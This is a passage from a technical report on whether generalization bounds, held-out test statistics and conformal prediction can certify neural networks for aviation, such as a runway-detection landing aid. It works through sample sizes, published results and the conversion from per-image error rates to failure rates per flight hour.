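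Changing the prior gave much lower bounds. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues used part of the training data to choose P and calculated the bound on the rest. Their bounds were about 1.5% on MNIST with all ten digits and 16.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues tried both kinds of prior in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They restricted training to a small number of directions in weight space, then encoded the result in as few bits as possible.

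| Dataset | Error limit, prior fixed in advance | Error limit, prior from part of the data | Lower limit compared with 10⁻³ | Lower limit compared with 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 14 times too high | 1,400 times too high |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 166 times too high | 16,600 times too high |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 409 times too high | 40,900 times too high |

The lower limits come largely from the data held back from the prior. If the team trains its network on half the images, centres the prior P on the result and changes nothing afterwards, the divergence between Q and P is zero and the other half of the images serves as a test set. A data-based prior is legitimate, but the closer Q stays to it, the less the bound differs from an ordinary test.

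The sample size limits how far better mathematics can lower these figures. With 60,000 images and 95% confidence, the lowest bound Seeger's version can give is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which requires no errors and no divergence. That is low enough for a target of 10⁻³ but 15 times too high for 10⁻⁵. Reaching 10⁻⁵ takes just over a million independent images, and more if there is any error or divergence.

### Objections to the approach

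Some researchers doubt that bounds of this kind can ever be tight for large networks. The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the correct labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones. Standard networks still learned all 50,000 training images without error, but they did no better than guessing on new images, so the generalization gap was about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the family of networks and the number of images has the same value for random labels as for correct ones. It must be at least as large as the random-label gap, which makes it useless for networks trained on correct labels.

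The experiment rules out VC bounds for such networks, but not bounds that depend on the trained weights. When Dziugaite and Roy repeated their calculation with random labels, their bound rose from 16% to 135%, which is at least a change in the right direction.

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) objected to a wider class of bounds, those that rely on uniform convergence, which requires a bound to hold for every network in a family at once. Most of the bounds above belong to this class. They found that several norm bounds grew as they added training data, although the networks' actual error rates fell. They then constructed a case in which uniform convergence fails completely. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, and it was almost always right on new points. But when they moved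 each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got nearly all of the moved points wrong.

The altered points are as likely a sample from the source as the original ones. A uniform bound on the size of the gap must therefore cover a sample on which this network errs nearly every time, even though its true error rate is close to zero, so the gap is almost 100%. Restricting the family to the networks that training produces does not help, because this network is one of them. The example is artificial, and nobody has shown that networks for runway images behave this way, but it means that a team cannot count on a better measure of complexity to fix the method.

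In *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit for networks with enough weights to fit far more data than they receive. The same training set and fitted network could have come from many sources, including some on which the network rarely errs and others on which it often does. A bound calculated from the training set and network alone has the same value for all these sources, so it must be loose for some. Taking the training algorithm into account helps only partly, because if the algorithm learns certain sources well, no bound can be tight for it on every source.

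An applicant's bound only needs to be tight for images of runways, not for every source. But the result implies that a tight bound requires an assumption about those images beyond the i.i.d. assumption, and the applicant would have to justify that assumption to the authority.

In PAC-Bayes, such an assumption can enter through the prior. *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel et al., 2025) shows that the best guarantee available depends only on how error rates are distributed among networks drawn from the prior, so the prior must already give enough probability to networks that perform well. For example, with ten million images, no training errors and 95% confidence, Seeger's version of the bound reaches 10⁻⁵ only if the divergence is below about 88, which requires good networks to have a prior probability of at least about 1 in 10³⁸. Even in Dziugaite and Roy's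 much simpler task, the divergence was about 5,000, far above 88. A prior that meets the condition will almost certainly come from earlier training, and the guarantee then depends mostly on how good that training was.

### What the MLEAP project measured

The MLEAP project tested bounds on aviation networks for EASA. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They selected 13 bounds from the literature, including norm, compression, PAC-Bayes and stability bounds. Stability bounds depend on how much the trained network changes when one training example changes.

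The first experiments used FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes, and six networks with between 567,000 and 22 million weights. The goal was to show that the gap in average loss was no more than 0.4. The measured gap met that target, but none of the bounds did. The lowest bound after training was 1.2, at 95% confidence.

The researchers then redesigned one network to suit the bounds and cut it to about 425,000 weights. One PAC-Bayes bound on the generalization gap fell from 14.4 to 0.8, while accuracy on test images fell from 91% to 89%. Adding a gap of 0.8 to the training loss gives an average loss of about 1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 37%. A network with that loss could still rank a wrong class first much of the time. A stability bound reached 0.54 for the same network, but its theorem assumes a convex loss, meaning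 one with a single valley, and the losses of neural networks are generally not convex.

The theory can give better values than these. EASA's MLEAP report describes the calculation on trained networks as a "naïve application of theorems", and the researchers mostly used networks trained without regard to the bound. Lotfi and colleagues trained theirs to improve the bound and obtained upper bounds on the FashionMNIST error rate of 32.8% with a fixed prior and 10.1% with a data-dependent one. Both bounds are informative, but 10.1% is 101 times the 10⁻³ yardstick.

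The results for the aviation networks depended heavily on size. For each network, the table gives the lowest of the four bounds that the researchers calculated for all three.

| Network | Weights | Lowest bound before training | Lowest bound after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents in aircraft skin from photographs | 7 million | 2,250 | 15 |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | 810 | 7 |
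| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for drones | About 13,000 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

The runway network would resemble the dent detector, which also locates objects in photographs. The bounds were vacuous for both the dent detector and the speech network, and the researchers estimated that tight bounds would require more than a billion training examples. Adding artificial images is not an easy way to reach that number. When the researchers added rotated and shifted copies of images to FashionMNIST, test loss fell until the training set reached 100,000 images, 40,000 of them copies, and then rose. They attributed the rise to a violation of the i.i.d. assumption, because the training set no longer resembled the test set.

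ACAS Xu is the one success. The network is small, and a table of correct outputs, like the one Christensen and colleagues used, supplies a very large amount of training data. Even here, the bound of 0.008 is eight times the 10⁻³ yardstick, and it limits the average loss, not the rate of wrong commands. The network estimates a cost for each possible manoeuvre, and the system chooses the one with the lowest cost. According to EASA's MLEAP report, two costs may differ by only 1%, in which case errors above 0.2% could change the command. A low average loss therefore doesn't rule out dangerous advice when the costs are close.

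In *MLEAP*, their summary of the project, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that the bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are inconclusive for deep ones. To support a claim of generalization, they would add evidence such as simulations of different operating conditions, statistical tests and a detailed analysis of the remaining errors.

### Loose bounds as a guide to design

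Defenders of these bounds can reply that a loose bound may still help compare designs. A bound that is 50 times too high for every candidate network can still rank them correctly. A development team could then use it before training to choose an architecture or decide whether to collect more data.

The evidence is mixed on whether complexity measures predict the generalization gap. EASA's MLEAP report cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2020), which tested various measures across many trained networks. Some norm-based measures were larger for networks that generalized better, the opposite of what was expected. Measures related to PAC-Bayes, which reflect how much the weights can vary without harming performance, did best overall.

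Valle-Pérez and Louis, in *Generalization bounds* (2020), list seven properties of a good bound. It should follow changes in the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the architecture and the training algorithm. It should also be reasonably close to the true error, quick to compute and rigorous. Their own PAC-Bayes bound assigns prior probability to the functions that networks compute, instead of to individual weights. In their experiments, it tracked data complexity, sample size and architecture, and was not vacuous. The bound could not distinguish between training algorithms, and they considered the results on speed and rigour promising but not conclusive.

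The MLEAP researchers had less success. Before training, most of their bounds ranked the network with the fewest weights best, and the top-ranked fully connected design had five layers and 567,000 weights. When the researchers compared training settings on validation images, the design that looked most likely to perform well on new data had 11 layers and 3.6 million weights. A runway team that followed the bounds would have chosen the smaller network, and would have needed held-out images to find that the larger one was the better candidate.

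## Bounds computed from a held-out test set

A bound computed from a held-out test set avoids the main weakness of training-data bounds, because the team freezes the network before using the test images and the bound has to cover only that network. The bound needs no complexity term, so for the same number of test images and errors, it has the same value for a network with ten thousand weights as for one with ten billion. The test images may still be unusually easy by chance, but if they are sampled independently, the binomial distribution limits how often that happens.

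*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the test as a game between a learner and a verifier, in which the learner must commit to a model before the verifier draws the examples. In certification, the applicant would be the learner, and the authority or an independent test team would be the verifier.

### From coin tosses to a limit on the error rate

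Suppose the frozen runway network errs on a fraction p of all images from the source, so that p is its out-of-sample error. Each independent test image is then a toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability p. The probability of k or fewer errors in n images is

B(n, k, p) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. The team knows n and k but not p, so it works backwards. It rules out every value of p for which a result this good would have had a probability below δ, and the largest value left is its upper limit. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934.

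The bound is wrong only if the number of errors falls in a range that had a probability below δ. Langford calls it "essentially, perfectly tight", because for all but the smallest error rates it is wrong almost exactly a fraction δ of the time. Better mathematics alone therefore can't lower the bound much, so a team that wants a lower one needs more images or further assumptions.

Hoeffding's inequality, the starting point of the training-data bounds, gives a simpler but looser limit. Its derivation has two steps. The first uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds a times its average with probability at most 1/a. Applying this to e^(−λ × number of errors), which is large when errors are few, and choosing the best positive λ gives, for a measured rate q = k/n below p,

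B(n, k, p) ≤ e^(−n × KL(q‖p)), with KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The second step replaces KL(q‖p) with 2(p − q)², which is never larger. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for p gives

E_out ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The second step loosens the bound only slightly when the error rate is near a half, but much more when errors are rare, because the number of errors then varies much less from sample to sample than Hoeffding's formula allows for. For example, if the network errs on 30 of 10,000 test images, the measured error rate is 0.3%. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's upper limit is 1.52%, while the exact binomial limit is 0.41%.

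### Tests without errors

If the network makes no errors, the binomial sum has a single term, (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the team needs about 3/p images. The table gives the number of independent images needed at this confidence for several error rates. In the last column, Hoeffding's tolerance equals the target, so the network would again have to make no errors.

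| Error rate to be shown | Binomial, no errors | Binomial, one error | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 15 billion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

These rates are per image, and converting them to rates per flight hour takes a further step. A bound of 10⁻³ requires only 3,000 test images, whereas the VC bound, which is computed from training data, needed about 10 billion. PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter than VC bounds, but *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes even the best of them as significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary test set.

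The binomial and Hoeffding columns differ for the same reason that the earlier bounds needed fewer samples when training was error-free. Blohm (2025) notes in *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* that the number of samples grows with 1/ε for checking that a rate is near zero, but with 1/ε² for measuring an arbitrary rate. A team that uses Hoeffding's formula by default could conclude that a target of 10⁻⁵ is infeasible when 300,000 images would be enough.

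Many people calculate a confidence interval by assuming that the measured error rate follows a normal distribution and estimating the distribution's width from the sample. Langford warns that this fails when errors are rare. If the network makes no errors on ten images, the estimated width is zero, and the interval wrongly implies that the network's true error rate is exactly zero.

If the team tests 3,000 images and the network errs on one, the upper limit on its error rate rises from 0.10% to 0.16%. Getting back to 0.10% would take about 4,700 images with only that one error. However, the team has to decide before the test whether to use 3,000 images and allow no errors, or 4,700 and allow one. If it starts with 3,000 and extends the test to 4,700 only after seeing one error, a network with a true error rate of exactly 0.10% has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises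 from 5% to 7.6%.

A network that meets the target can also fail the test. A network with an error rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times lower than a target of 10⁻³, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 images and so failing a test that allows none. Testing on 4,700 images and allowing one error reduces the chance of failure to 8%. To have a 90% chance of passing the zero-error test, a network would need an error rate about 28 times lower than the target.

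### What 95% confidence is worth

At 95% confidence, a network whose error rate is above the limit has at most a one in 20 chance of passing. That is an ordinary standard in science, but it sits oddly beside a target of 10⁻⁹. Suppose the team shows that ε = 10⁻⁹ with δ = 0.05. With probability up to δ, the sample was misleading and the limit doesn't hold. Otherwise, the network errs on the next image with probability at most ε. Taking both cases together,

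Pr(error on the next image) ≤ ε + δ = 0.050000001

The confidence statement alone therefore supports a figure of about 5%, not one in a billion. To reduce the sum to 10⁻⁹, the team would need to test about 25 billion images without an error, eight times as many as before.

The sum is pessimistic because it counts any network that wrongly passes the test as wrong on every image, and such a network would never pass. If passing requires zero errors on n images, a network with error rate p passes and then errs on the next image with probability p(1 − p)^n. This probability is at most about 0.37/n, or about 10⁻¹⁰ for 3 billion images.

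Passengers fly only with networks that have passed the test. If a company submitted only poor networks, every network that passed would have done so by chance. To turn the test's confidence level into a probability of failure in service, an assessor has to know how good submitted networks usually are, and a test of one network can't show that.

### Choosing between networks and reusing the test set

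For bounds that don't depend on model complexity, EASA refers applicants to Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their bound allows the team to choose among M networks using the same n held-out images:

E_out ≤ E_val + 2C ln(M/δ) / (3n) + √( 2γ² ln(M/δ) / n )

Here E_val is the chosen network's average loss on the held-out images, C is the most that the loss on one image can differ from the true average loss, and γ² is an upper limit on the variance of the loss. The bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. Choosing among M candidate networks loosens it through the logarithm of M, as in the finite-set bound.

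Kawaguchi and colleagues work through an example with 10,000 images, 90% confidence and the cautious values C = 1 and γ² = 1. The formula adds 6.94 percentage points to the measured error rate for a billion candidates and 7.94 for a trillion. (The paper gives 6.94 for a trillion candidates, but that is the value for a billion.) With γ² = 0.0025, the formula adds only 0.49 points for a billion candidates.

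The lower figure is less useful than it looks when the team is counting errors. The variance is then p(1 − p), so setting γ² to 0.0025 assumes that every candidate errs on less than about 0.25% of images or on nearly all of them. An applicant who could justify that assumption wouldn't need a bound of 0.49 points. For counted errors, the exact binomial limit with δ/M in place of δ serves the same purpose without the assumption. The formula is more helpful for other measures, such as the average distance in pixels between predicted and true corners.

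With the binomial limit, a target of 10⁻³ and no errors, the team needs 3,000 images for one network, 6,000 to choose among 20, and about 17,000 to choose among a million. It also needs more images if one sample has to support several claims. Blohm notes that confidence weakens with each additional hypothesis tested on the same data, so a team that wants separate limits on missed runways, false detections and misplaced corners should divide δ by three.

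These bounds assume that the candidates do not depend on the test images. Suppose the network errs on 12 of them. The engineers see that most of the 12 show wet runways at dusk, add similar images to the training set and train again. The new network makes no errors on the same test. It may well be better, but the result can't show by how much, because the engineers used the test images to decide what to add to the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues require M to count every network that such a search could have reached, which nobody can list, and not just the two that the team tried.

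Kaindl and Kramer propose a loop in which developers train a network, calculate an error bound, and retrain with more data if the bound is insufficient. They recognize that the changes to training may break the assumption that training and test data have the same distribution, and they call their procedure a heuristic use of statistics. If developers also used the same test set in every round, the loop would tend to stop when the network suited those particular images.

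A team can repeat a test in two valid ways. It can collect new images for each round and divide δ between the rounds. With five rounds at 99% confidence each, this takes 4,600 images per round, or 23,000 in all. Or it can leave the images with an independent tester who reports only "pass" or "fail". If the team stops at the first pass, the only test result it has when it trains the next network is that all the earlier ones failed. Ten rounds can then produce only ten possible networks, so M is 10 and one set of 5,300 images is enough to test them all. But the engineers never see which images caused the failures, which is the information they most need to improve the network.

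### Frames from the same approach

A camera records hundreds of images during a landing approach, so a large test set can contain few approaches. If glare hides the runway in one frame, it probably hides the runway in the next, so errors within an approach tend to occur together. The correlation ρ between the errors on two frames of the same approach measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the network errs on either every frame of an approach or none.

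Suppose each approach has m frames, the variance of the result on one frame is σ², and the correlation between the results on any two frames is ρ. The variance of the number of errors in the approach is then mσ² from the individual frames plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the correlation between pairs. This total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent frames, so the team should divide its number of frames by that factor. With 1,000 approaches of 500 frames and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 50.9, and the 500,000 frames are worth about 9,800 independent ones. If the network made no errors, a team that ignored the correlation would report an upper limit of 6 × 10⁻⁶. The corrected limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, but this is only a rough guide because the factor describes the variance and not the probability of seeing no errors.

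A faster camera hardly helps, because as m grows, the number of independent frames each approach is equivalent to levels off at 1/ρ, which is ten in this example. At ten frames a second, a team could record 3 billion frames in under ten years of continuous filming, but it would need 300 million approaches to get the equivalent of 3 billion independent frames.

The correlation between errors is also hard to estimate. If the network made no errors, the team has no data to estimate it from, and estimates from an earlier, worse network may not apply. Counting whole approaches is safer. If the network makes no errors in 1,000 independent approaches, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of approaches contain an error.

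Even separate approaches may not be independent, because they share runways, weather, cameras and aircraft. A thousand landings at 20 airports may provide little evidence about landings at a twenty-first. Langford describes independent sampling from one distribution as the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify. In Langford's example of predicting rain, the assumption is a reasonable approximation for days far apart.

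### Errors in the labels

A test counts disagreements between the network and the labels, so mistakes in the labels affect the count. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and the team wants to show an error rate of 10⁻⁵ with 300,000 images. Even a perfect network would disagree with about 300 labels. The team can review these disagreements and correct the labels, but it will miss images where the network and the label are wrong in the same way.

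Shared mistakes are likely because the network learned from labels that the same people or software produced. On some runways, for example, the line where landings should begin lies well beyond the start of the pavement. If annotators regularly mark the start of the pavement instead, the network will learn to do the same, and the test will count its answers as correct. To support a rate of 10⁻⁵ by random checks, the team would have to inspect about 300,000 images on which the network and label agree and find no shared mistakes. Checking the labels against an independent measurement, such as the aircraft's recorded satellite position, may be more practical.

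### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out images in another way. Instead of limiting how often an answer is wrong, it widens each answer until it is right often enough. Suppose the first stage of a landing system draws a box around the runway. The team runs the frozen network on n calibration images and records how many pixels each box would have to grow to contain the whole runway. It sorts these values from smallest to largest, takes the one in position

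⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and enlarges every later box by that amount. Here α is the permitted miss rate. The growth that a new image needs is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the calibration values, so the enlarged box fails to contain the runway with probability at most α. The argument works for any network. It requires only that the images be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is slightly weaker than being i.i.d.

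The list has only n values, so the position can't be greater than n, and α can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A miss rate of 10⁻³ requires at least 999 calibration images, 10⁻⁵ requires 99,999, and 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion. With fewer calibration images, the theory can guarantee only a box that covers the entire image, which is a vacuous guarantee.

These sample sizes are a third of those for a test without errors, but the guarantee is weaker. The miss rate α is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, with no separate δ for the one it did draw. With 999 images and α = 10⁻³, the margin is the largest growth in the calibration set, and there is a 5% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.3%. Blohm derives the sample size needed for the largest value to be a limit with a stated confidence. It is the same as for a test without errors, about 3,000 images for a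 miss rate of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction lets the team bound the size of the network's errors, which a simple count doesn't, but rare errors require just as much data for the same confidence.

Researchers from Airbus and several French institutes applied the method to runway images in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They trained two standard object detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on both real and synthetic ones. They calculated a separate margin for each side of the bounding box and gave each side a quarter of α. They set α at 0.3, so the enlarged boxes had to contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. The boxes did so between 73.9% and 77.1% of the time, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side.

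The margins matter because the next stage of the system looks for the runway's corners inside the box. On a 100-point score that counts a detection only if the box contains the entire runway, the detectors scored about 1 without the margins and between 53 and 57 with them. The original detectors had scored 97 and 98 on the usual measure of overlap.

A permitted miss rate of 30% is 300 times higher than 10⁻³, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not establish a level of safety. For a rate of 10⁻³, dividing α by four raises the minimum number of calibration images to 3,999, which is more than the 2,315 images in the whole test set. The researchers expect lower values of α to produce larger boxes. The guarantee covers only runways that the network detects, because a missed runway has no box to enlarge.

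*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) avoids dividing α by using Yang and Pavone's method for networks that locate several points on an object. For each calibration image, the method multiplies the error at each point by the network's confidence in that point and keeps the largest product. The calibrated threshold gives a disk around each predicted point, smaller where the network is more confident. All the true points lie inside their disks simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. A runway team could draw such disks around the four predicted runway corners and calculate the range of aircraft positions consistent with them. If the range were too wide, the system could discard the image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists conformal prediction among the ways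 to discard images during a vision-based landing.

### The infeasibility argument

Two papers from 1993 applied similar arithmetic to ordinary flight software. To show a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit. With a thousand units running day and night, the test would last about 340 years.

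Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software in an aircraft has a failure rate. Software on its own is either correct or incorrect, but in an aircraft its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. They then consider a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000.

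However, one failure is weak evidence. Suppose the testers want to distinguish this system from one that is ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. Butler and Finelli calculate that the testers would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 units.

Repairing the software as failures appear doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the falling failure rates of six experimental programs, whose developers had removed bugs one at a time, to the required level. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach that level would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. A team that retrains its network after each error faces the same difficulty, because the rarest errors take longest to appear.

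Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no knowledge and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

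t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure thus has an even chance of running for 1,000 more. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must already have run for a billion. An assessor can start with a more favourable belief, but to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the assessor must essentially have believed so beforehand. The scientific support for that belief has to come from somewhere other than the test.

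Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the requirement unreasonable, because even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli see two unattractive options, which are to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or to give up measuring whether systems meet it.

Testing can still support less demanding requirements. Suppose an airline installs the runway network in 100 aircraft without letting it control anything, and each aircraft lands eight times a day. If the network makes no errors and the approaches count as independent, the airline can show an error rate of at most 10⁻³ per approach in four days and at most 10⁻⁵ in about a year. Showing a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ would take about 10,000 years.

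Researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and objects to readers who attribute a fixed limit to its authors, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. It also rejects the use of their argument to defend certification without any numbers.

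They add that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible since 1993. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, which is the means of deciding whether each answer is correct. For the runway network, the labels are the oracle. If label mistakes are more frequent than the error rate the team wants to show, more images add almost no evidence.

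## From errors per image to failures per flight hour

Bounds computed from training data or test sets limit a network's error rate or average loss per image. A safety assessment needs the rate of a failure condition per flight hour, or its probability per landing. Converting one to the other depends on how the rest of the system handles a wrong answer and whether errors tend to cluster in successive images. Such clustering can change the result by a factor of almost a million.

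### Which errors count as failures

Engineers start from a failure's effect on the aircraft. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) classifies the failure conditions of the landing system that Daedalean studied with the FAA. The system is for light aircraft in daylight and good visibility.

| Failure condition | Guidance shown to a pilot | Fully autonomous landing |
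|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |

The guidance function therefore needs development assurance level C when it advises a pilot and level A when it lands the aircraft by itself. In a roadmap from about 2022, Daedalean planned to certify the pilot aid at level C in 2023 and an emergency automatic landing function at level B in 2024.

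A missed runway usually leads to lost guidance and a misplaced one to wrong guidance, so the runway team needs a separate bound for each. The severity class also depends on the circumstances. For a system that looks for other aircraft, Cima and colleagues rate an unannounced loss of function as major if no aircraft is on a collision course and hazardous if one is. An engineer might multiply the error rate by the frequency of the dangerous circumstance, but only if errors are no more common in that circumstance than in others. Low sun, for example, makes the network more likely to misplace the runway and the pilot less likely to notice.

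A numerical output is nearly always slightly wrong, so the team has to choose how large an error must be to count. The threshold should come from the position error that the aircraft can tolerate, but a network error that is harmless on one approach may be dangerous on another. Daedalean's network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's lines, such as the point where its edges appear to meet. It does not output the runway's corners, because trees can hide them and a small error in one can cause a large error in altitude. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how sensitive the aircraft's calculated position is to each number. The sensitivity is low when the aircraft is within a kilometre of the runway and in line with it. When the aircraft is far to one side, a small error in one of the angles can shift the calculated position considerably.

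A bound on the average error does little to limit large errors. If the average corner error is one pixel, the network could be perfect on 999 images and wrong by 1,000 pixels on the next. A limit on the standard deviation helps only slightly. Without further assumptions, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most one error in 100,000 is more than 316 standard deviations from the mean. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution lowers that figure to 4.4.

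The Daedalean study makes that assumption. It divides each error by the standard deviation that the network predicts for that image, and treats the ratios as normally distributed. For illustration, it treats the validation results as if they came from a test set of a million independent images. With a δ of 10⁻⁷ for all the limits together, the average ratio for the horizontal position of the meeting point lies between 0.255 and 0.313, and its standard deviation between 0.37 and 0.74. Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six images a second, and 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label them.

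These limits are narrow, but they apply to the ratio, not the error in pixels or metres, so a large error passes if the network also predicts a large uncertainty. The measured ratios departed from a normal distribution mostly at the extremes, where failures occur. Balduzzi and colleagues also left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. Aircraft landing at that runway would encounter the same bias on every approach.

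### From images to hours

At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images an hour. If every error causes a major failure condition, a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour allows

10⁻⁵ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors per image

A team would need to test about 11 billion independent images without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image. For a catastrophic failure condition, the permitted rate is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

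The landing network runs for only part of each flight. Daedalean's system gives guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, which takes about 90 seconds at 70 knots, or 900 images at ten per second. If each flight lasts an hour and includes one approach, the target per landing is 10⁻⁵, and the permitted rate rises to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per image. For ten-hour flights, the target per landing would be 10⁻⁴, because an average per flight hour spreads the risk of one landing over the whole flight.

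This conversion does not require errors to be independent. The expected number of errors is the error rate times the number of images, however the errors cluster, and the probability of at least one error can't exceed the expected number. But the conversion is very demanding, because it treats an error on a single image as a failure. Real systems combine many images, and the argument for allowing a higher error rate depends on how they combine them.

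### When filtering over time helps

Daedalean's system uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's next position from its recent movement and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The filter gives less weight to measurements that the network marks as uncertain, and one bad measurement moves the output only a little.

A simpler rule makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the guidance fails only after three successive errors, and the network errs on one image in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the expected number of failures per hour is

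36,000 × (10⁻³)³ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵

Now suppose the network still errs on one image in 1,000 overall, but an error persists to the next image with probability 0.9. The expected number is

36,000 × 10⁻³ × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 29

This counts every image that completes a run of three errors. A run longer than three is counted more than once, so the 29 come from about three separate episodes an hour. A bound on the error rate per image can't be used to distinguish these two networks, because the rate is 10⁻³ for both.

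Tolerating more successive errors is a poor way to reduce the failure rate when errors persist. To bring the expected number of failures below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the system would have to tolerate 144 successive errors and fail only at the 145th, more than 14 seconds after the first. At 70 knots, the aircraft would travel more than 500 metres in that time without a correct measurement.

Cima and colleagues describe why an error may disappear or continue in the next image. The network may have an isolated weak spot, where changing a single pixel would restore the right answer. The next image differs slightly, so the error probably disappears. Alternatively, the aircraft may be in conditions that are inherently difficult or rare in the training data. The next image comes from the same conditions, so the error is likely to continue.

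One approach treats the network as a noisy sensor, for which engineers have well-established filtering methods. Those methods usually require errors that average zero, have a known spread and are uncorrelated over time. A generalization bound establishes none of these properties. It limits the average size of the errors regardless of their direction, so it can't show that errors to the left and right cancel out. If the network places every runway two metres too far left, filtering will give a smooth position estimate that is still two metres off. Cima and colleagues suggest testing statistically whether the errors average zero and examining parts of the operating conditions separately.

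The Daedalean study measured how long errors persist, using the correlation time, which is roughly how far apart in time two images must be for their errors to count as unrelated. Averaged over real approaches in the training set, the correlation times for five of the network's outputs were between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds. If the correlation fades at a steady rate, then at the system's six images a second, errors in successive images have a correlation of about 0.9. The study measured errors of all sizes, so large errors may persist for more or less time than this. The calculation also subtracts each series' average error first, so a constant offset throughout an approach does not count as correlation.

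Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete analysis should deal with this correlation, but their examples leave it out. They simulated two approaches 20 times each, drawing a new error independently for every image. The Kalman filter removed the large outliers. It would be expected to do well in this simulation because its design assumes independent errors.

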